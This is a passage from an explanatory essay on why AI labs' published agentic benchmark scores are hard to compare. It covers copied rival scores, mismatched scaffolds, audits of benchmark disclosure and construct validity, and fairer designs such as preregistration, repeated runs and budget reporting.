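Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, warns against reading these scores as a ranking, because the companies only partly disclosed their test conditions, which sometimes differed. The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, so chance alone could account for their order. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* lists 95% margins of 4 or 5 points for the leading models on an earlier version of the public leaderboard. With such margins, chance would not usually produce a gap as large as the 8 points between Muse Spark and Fable, but a difference in setup could still explain it.

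The tables also disagreed about the same models. Marie gives four of these scores on AutomationBench, and Tenten, a digital agency, read Muse Spark's from Meta's comparison card:

| | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 49.4% |

Both tables put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Muse Spark trails Opus 5 by 0.9 points in Meta's table, but would lead by 22.5 if its score were compared with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5. Marie suspects that the companies used different benchmark versions, scaffolds, tools, budgets or scoring.

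Some announcements reused scores from earlier ones. Google took Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement, while Meta reported 68.3% for the same model. OpenAI's table repeats a row of four Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Anthropic's table and adds Google's score for Gemini. Marie considers this strong evidence of copying, though the companies may have drawn on the same public leaderboard, which Google named as its source.

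The developers' methodology pages are more informative than the tables. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* explains that, unless otherwise stated, rivals' scores are those the rivals reported themselves, at the highest reasoning setting for which a result exists. Google ran the rival models itself only where it found no published score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) names the source of the scores for each benchmark.

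Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark, describes a scaffold with a command line and a file editor. Meta averaged 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, but only 10 for the rival Grok 4.2, which makes Grok's score slightly less precise but doesn't bias it. Meta also repaired faulty tests for three of the 500 problems, as Google had done, which could raise a score by up to 0.6 points. Readers can allow for these differences if they find this document, but not from the chart alone.

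### When copying a score is reasonable

Marie considers it acceptable to quote a public result if the developer names the source and the test conditions are the same. Running a rival's model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup can be worse than quoting its published score. The reinforcement-learning papers that understated their starting models' performance had run their own tests, and some would have had a fairer baseline if they had copied the model developer's score. A developer also has much less incentive than a competitor to find the best setup for that competitor's model.

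Reusing a rival model's existing score becomes misleading when only the new model benefits from a fresh test. The new model's developer may have tried many configurations and chosen the newest scaffold and the highest reasoning effort, while the rival's score comes from an older test at lower effort. A copied score therefore needs its source, date and setup beside it. If the setup is unknown or differs from the new model's, the difference between the two scores is not an estimate of the difference between the models.

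### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and an afternoon's reading did not reveal whether the numbers were comparable. They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones for language models. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories, depending on how much it and its public code disclosed:

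| | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and computing environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper gave the cost of running the models, and none identified its computing environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change. Some gave a version name, but the owner can replace the contents without changing the name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They suggest that testing software should automatically write a file of settings, costs and failures after every run.

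They are wrong to partly blame the scaffold category for the agent papers' lower average. The agent papers scored above their own average in that category, so leaving it out would lower the average from 0.38 to 0.36. Cost scoring was also uneven. MBPP, an older programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting training costs, while SWE-bench got zero even though its paper reported them too. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the older papers' average to 0.59, so the gap would remain.

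One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, and for two agent papers used only the abstract and the code's introductory page. The sample covers papers that introduced benchmarks, not later announcements of scores on those benchmarks.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, though the study relies on a shared database, so settings that developers published elsewhere may count as missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, all results came from a single party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

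### Whether the benchmark measures what it claims

Even full disclosure and a matched re-test show only that one model solves more of the benchmark's tasks than another. Whether that result is evidence of better "reasoning" or "coding" depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the ability, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

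Bean and colleagues give AIME as one example. Contestants may not use calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, has a related flaw because it tests arithmetic as well as reasoning. Its creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose having the model write an expression for the scorer to calculate, so that results would be comparable whether or not testers supply a calculator.

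The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that matter in product launches. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 reviewed twice (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 53.4% figure counts papers that offered evidence of validity, but a benchmark can have such evidence without being valid.

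### Running all four combinations

The most direct way to divide credit for a gain between the model and the setup is to test the old and new models in both the old and new setups. The developer freezes each setup, including the task version and scorer, and publishes the four average scores. The developer can treat a setup with many changed parts as one unit, so there are still only four combinations. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* describes a larger version of this design, which ran open models with every revision of a software library on identical hardware.

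Each cell needs several runs, because the interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference. If the average in each cell has a standard error of s, the difference between two cells has a standard error of √2 × s. The interaction uses all four cells, so its standard error is 2s. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is at the low end for coding agents. With one run per cell, the interaction would have a standard error of 3 points, so the 6-point interaction in the invented example at the beginning would be only two standard errors from zero. Four runs per cell would halve the standard error.

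Readers can't tell from the four scores which part of the setup helped or whether there was contamination. If engineers fitted the new setup to the new model, the comparison also favors that model unless they spend the same effort adapting the setup to the old model.

Finding which part of a system caused a score gain takes ablations or narrower tests. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), who work at Google, describe engineers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. Mullen and Gunderman recommend testing particular behaviors. For example, a test of whether an agent checks its work before submitting could show that a prompt change altered that behavior, but not how much of the overall gain came from the change.

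### Joining two trend lines

When a benchmark or its software changes, the testers should run old models in the new setup before they connect the old scores to the new ones. These models must include both weak and strong ones, because a change can affect them differently, as METR found when its estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 moved in opposite directions. If every model's score shifts by about the same amount, the testers can adjust the old scores. Otherwise they should plot the old and new scores as separate lines.

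Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which old scores remain usable. The first number changes when the tasks, tools or computing resources change, and testers must then run the agents again. The second changes when only the scorer changes, so testers can rescore the saved work. A change in the third number doesn't affect scores. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and reset the time and hardware limits, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from version 3.0.

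Testers can use an overlap to measure the effect of a change in method, but not to establish which version is better. It is also little help in estimating the effect on models that score far outside its range. If the weakest model in the overlap scores 40%, testers would have to guess how the change would affect one that scored 5%.

### One fixed scaffold and the best one

Testers can report two scores for each model, one from a fixed scaffold that every model uses and one from the best scaffold they could find for that model. Readers can use the first to compare models under the same conditions and the second to judge what a skilled user could achieve. If a model's two scores differ widely, its rank may depend on the scaffold.

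The fixed scaffold can be unfair to a model trained in a different one. Meta, for example, says it "co-trained" Muse Spark 1.2 with its own coding agent, Muse Code (quoted in Willison 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Testers with the budget could use two or three unrelated fixed scaffolds and report the range. When they publish the score from the best scaffold, they should also report how much effort they spent on each model.

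Neither column shows whether the model or the scaffold made the important decisions. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a map that shows which of the two makes each decision, such as when to retry or submit. Software that draws these maps got 13 or 14 of 15 decisions right in each of three trials, but the trials covered only the researchers' own three scaffolds.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

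Before testing a new model, a developer can write down which older model will be the baseline, which setups and budgets both models will get, how many runs will count, and what result would justify crediting the new model with a gain. Publishing a dated copy prevents the developer from choosing the most flattering baseline afterwards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this kind of preregistration best practice, and counts drafting the report before the model arrives as part of it.

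A comparison is still unfair if the plan specifies a weak baseline, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer had already tried the comparison privately. Developers who discover a bug or a better method halfway through should be free to change the plan, as long as they publish the original plan, the change and both results.

The network also recommends tuning prompts and settings on different tasks from those that produce the final score. Its starting point is a few tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, and evaluators should record the settings they discarded. This prevents them from fitting the setup to the final tasks, but it leaves fewer of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks, the final test would have about 18 to 27. At a success rate of 80%, 27 tasks give a standard error of

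√(0.8 × 0.2 / 27) = 0.077,

or nearly 8 points. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. For a benchmark this small, it may be better to tune on a different benchmark and keep all 89 tasks for the final score.

### Publishing budgets and repeated runs

A score should come with the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and with the amounts the model used. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Readers who see only the accuracy can't tell whether a gain came from a better model or a longer attempt. Scores at several limits are more useful still, since they show whether the new model leads at every limit or only at the highest.

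Repeated runs show how much of a difference is luck. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. But repetition removes only part of the uncertainty, because the benchmark's tasks are themselves a sample of the work that people care about. For n independent tasks with k runs each, the standard error of the average is

√(B/n + W/(nk)),

where B is the variation in difficulty between tasks and W is the average variation between runs of the same task. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model succeeds 80% of the time on half of them and 20% on the rest. B is then 0.09 and W is 0.16. The standard error is 5.0 points with one run, 3.5 with five, and never less than 3.0, however many runs the testers make. Only more tasks would reduce it further.

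When two models attempt the same tasks, some of this uncertainty cancels out, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Readers can calculate how much only if the testers publish results for each task. Repeated runs and more tasks reduce random error, but they don't correct a biased setup. If the old model has a faulty prompt, a hundred runs will still give the wrong baseline.

### Cost, retired models and secrecy

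Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model. That is a minor expense for a company launching a commercial model, at least for one or two headline benchmarks, but it may be too much for a university group. The group could instead run the four combinations on a random sample of tasks, which widens the margins of error but doesn't favor either model. It should announce the sample, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that papers sometimes report results on part of a benchmark without explaining how that part was chosen.

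Retired models are harder for outsiders to retest than for the developer, which may still have the weights and can then run the old model in the new setup even after closing public access. Outsiders have to test the model before it disappears and save its full outputs. They can apply a new scorer to those outputs later, but testing a new scaffold or time limit requires running the model again. They should also record the test date, because a company can put new weights behind an old model name. If nobody can run the old model, reports should publish its score and setup without dividing the gain between the model and the setup.

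Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A prompt or scaffold may be a trade secret, and publishing transcripts can reveal test questions that later models will then train on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's reporting format avoids some of the conflict between privacy and disclosure by accepting a digest of the prompt instead of its text. Readers can then confirm that two models got the same prompt without seeing it, though they can't judge whether it suited one model better. Judging that would require an outside tester with access to the prompt and both models, and permission to publish the scores.

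Leaderboard operators can require better reports before developers agree on a standard. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that operators ask for a settings file with every score and group results that share a benchmark version and scaffold. According to Tenten, Terminal-Bench already lists the agent, model and reasoning effort in separate columns, so a reader can look for two models that ran in the same agent at the same effort.
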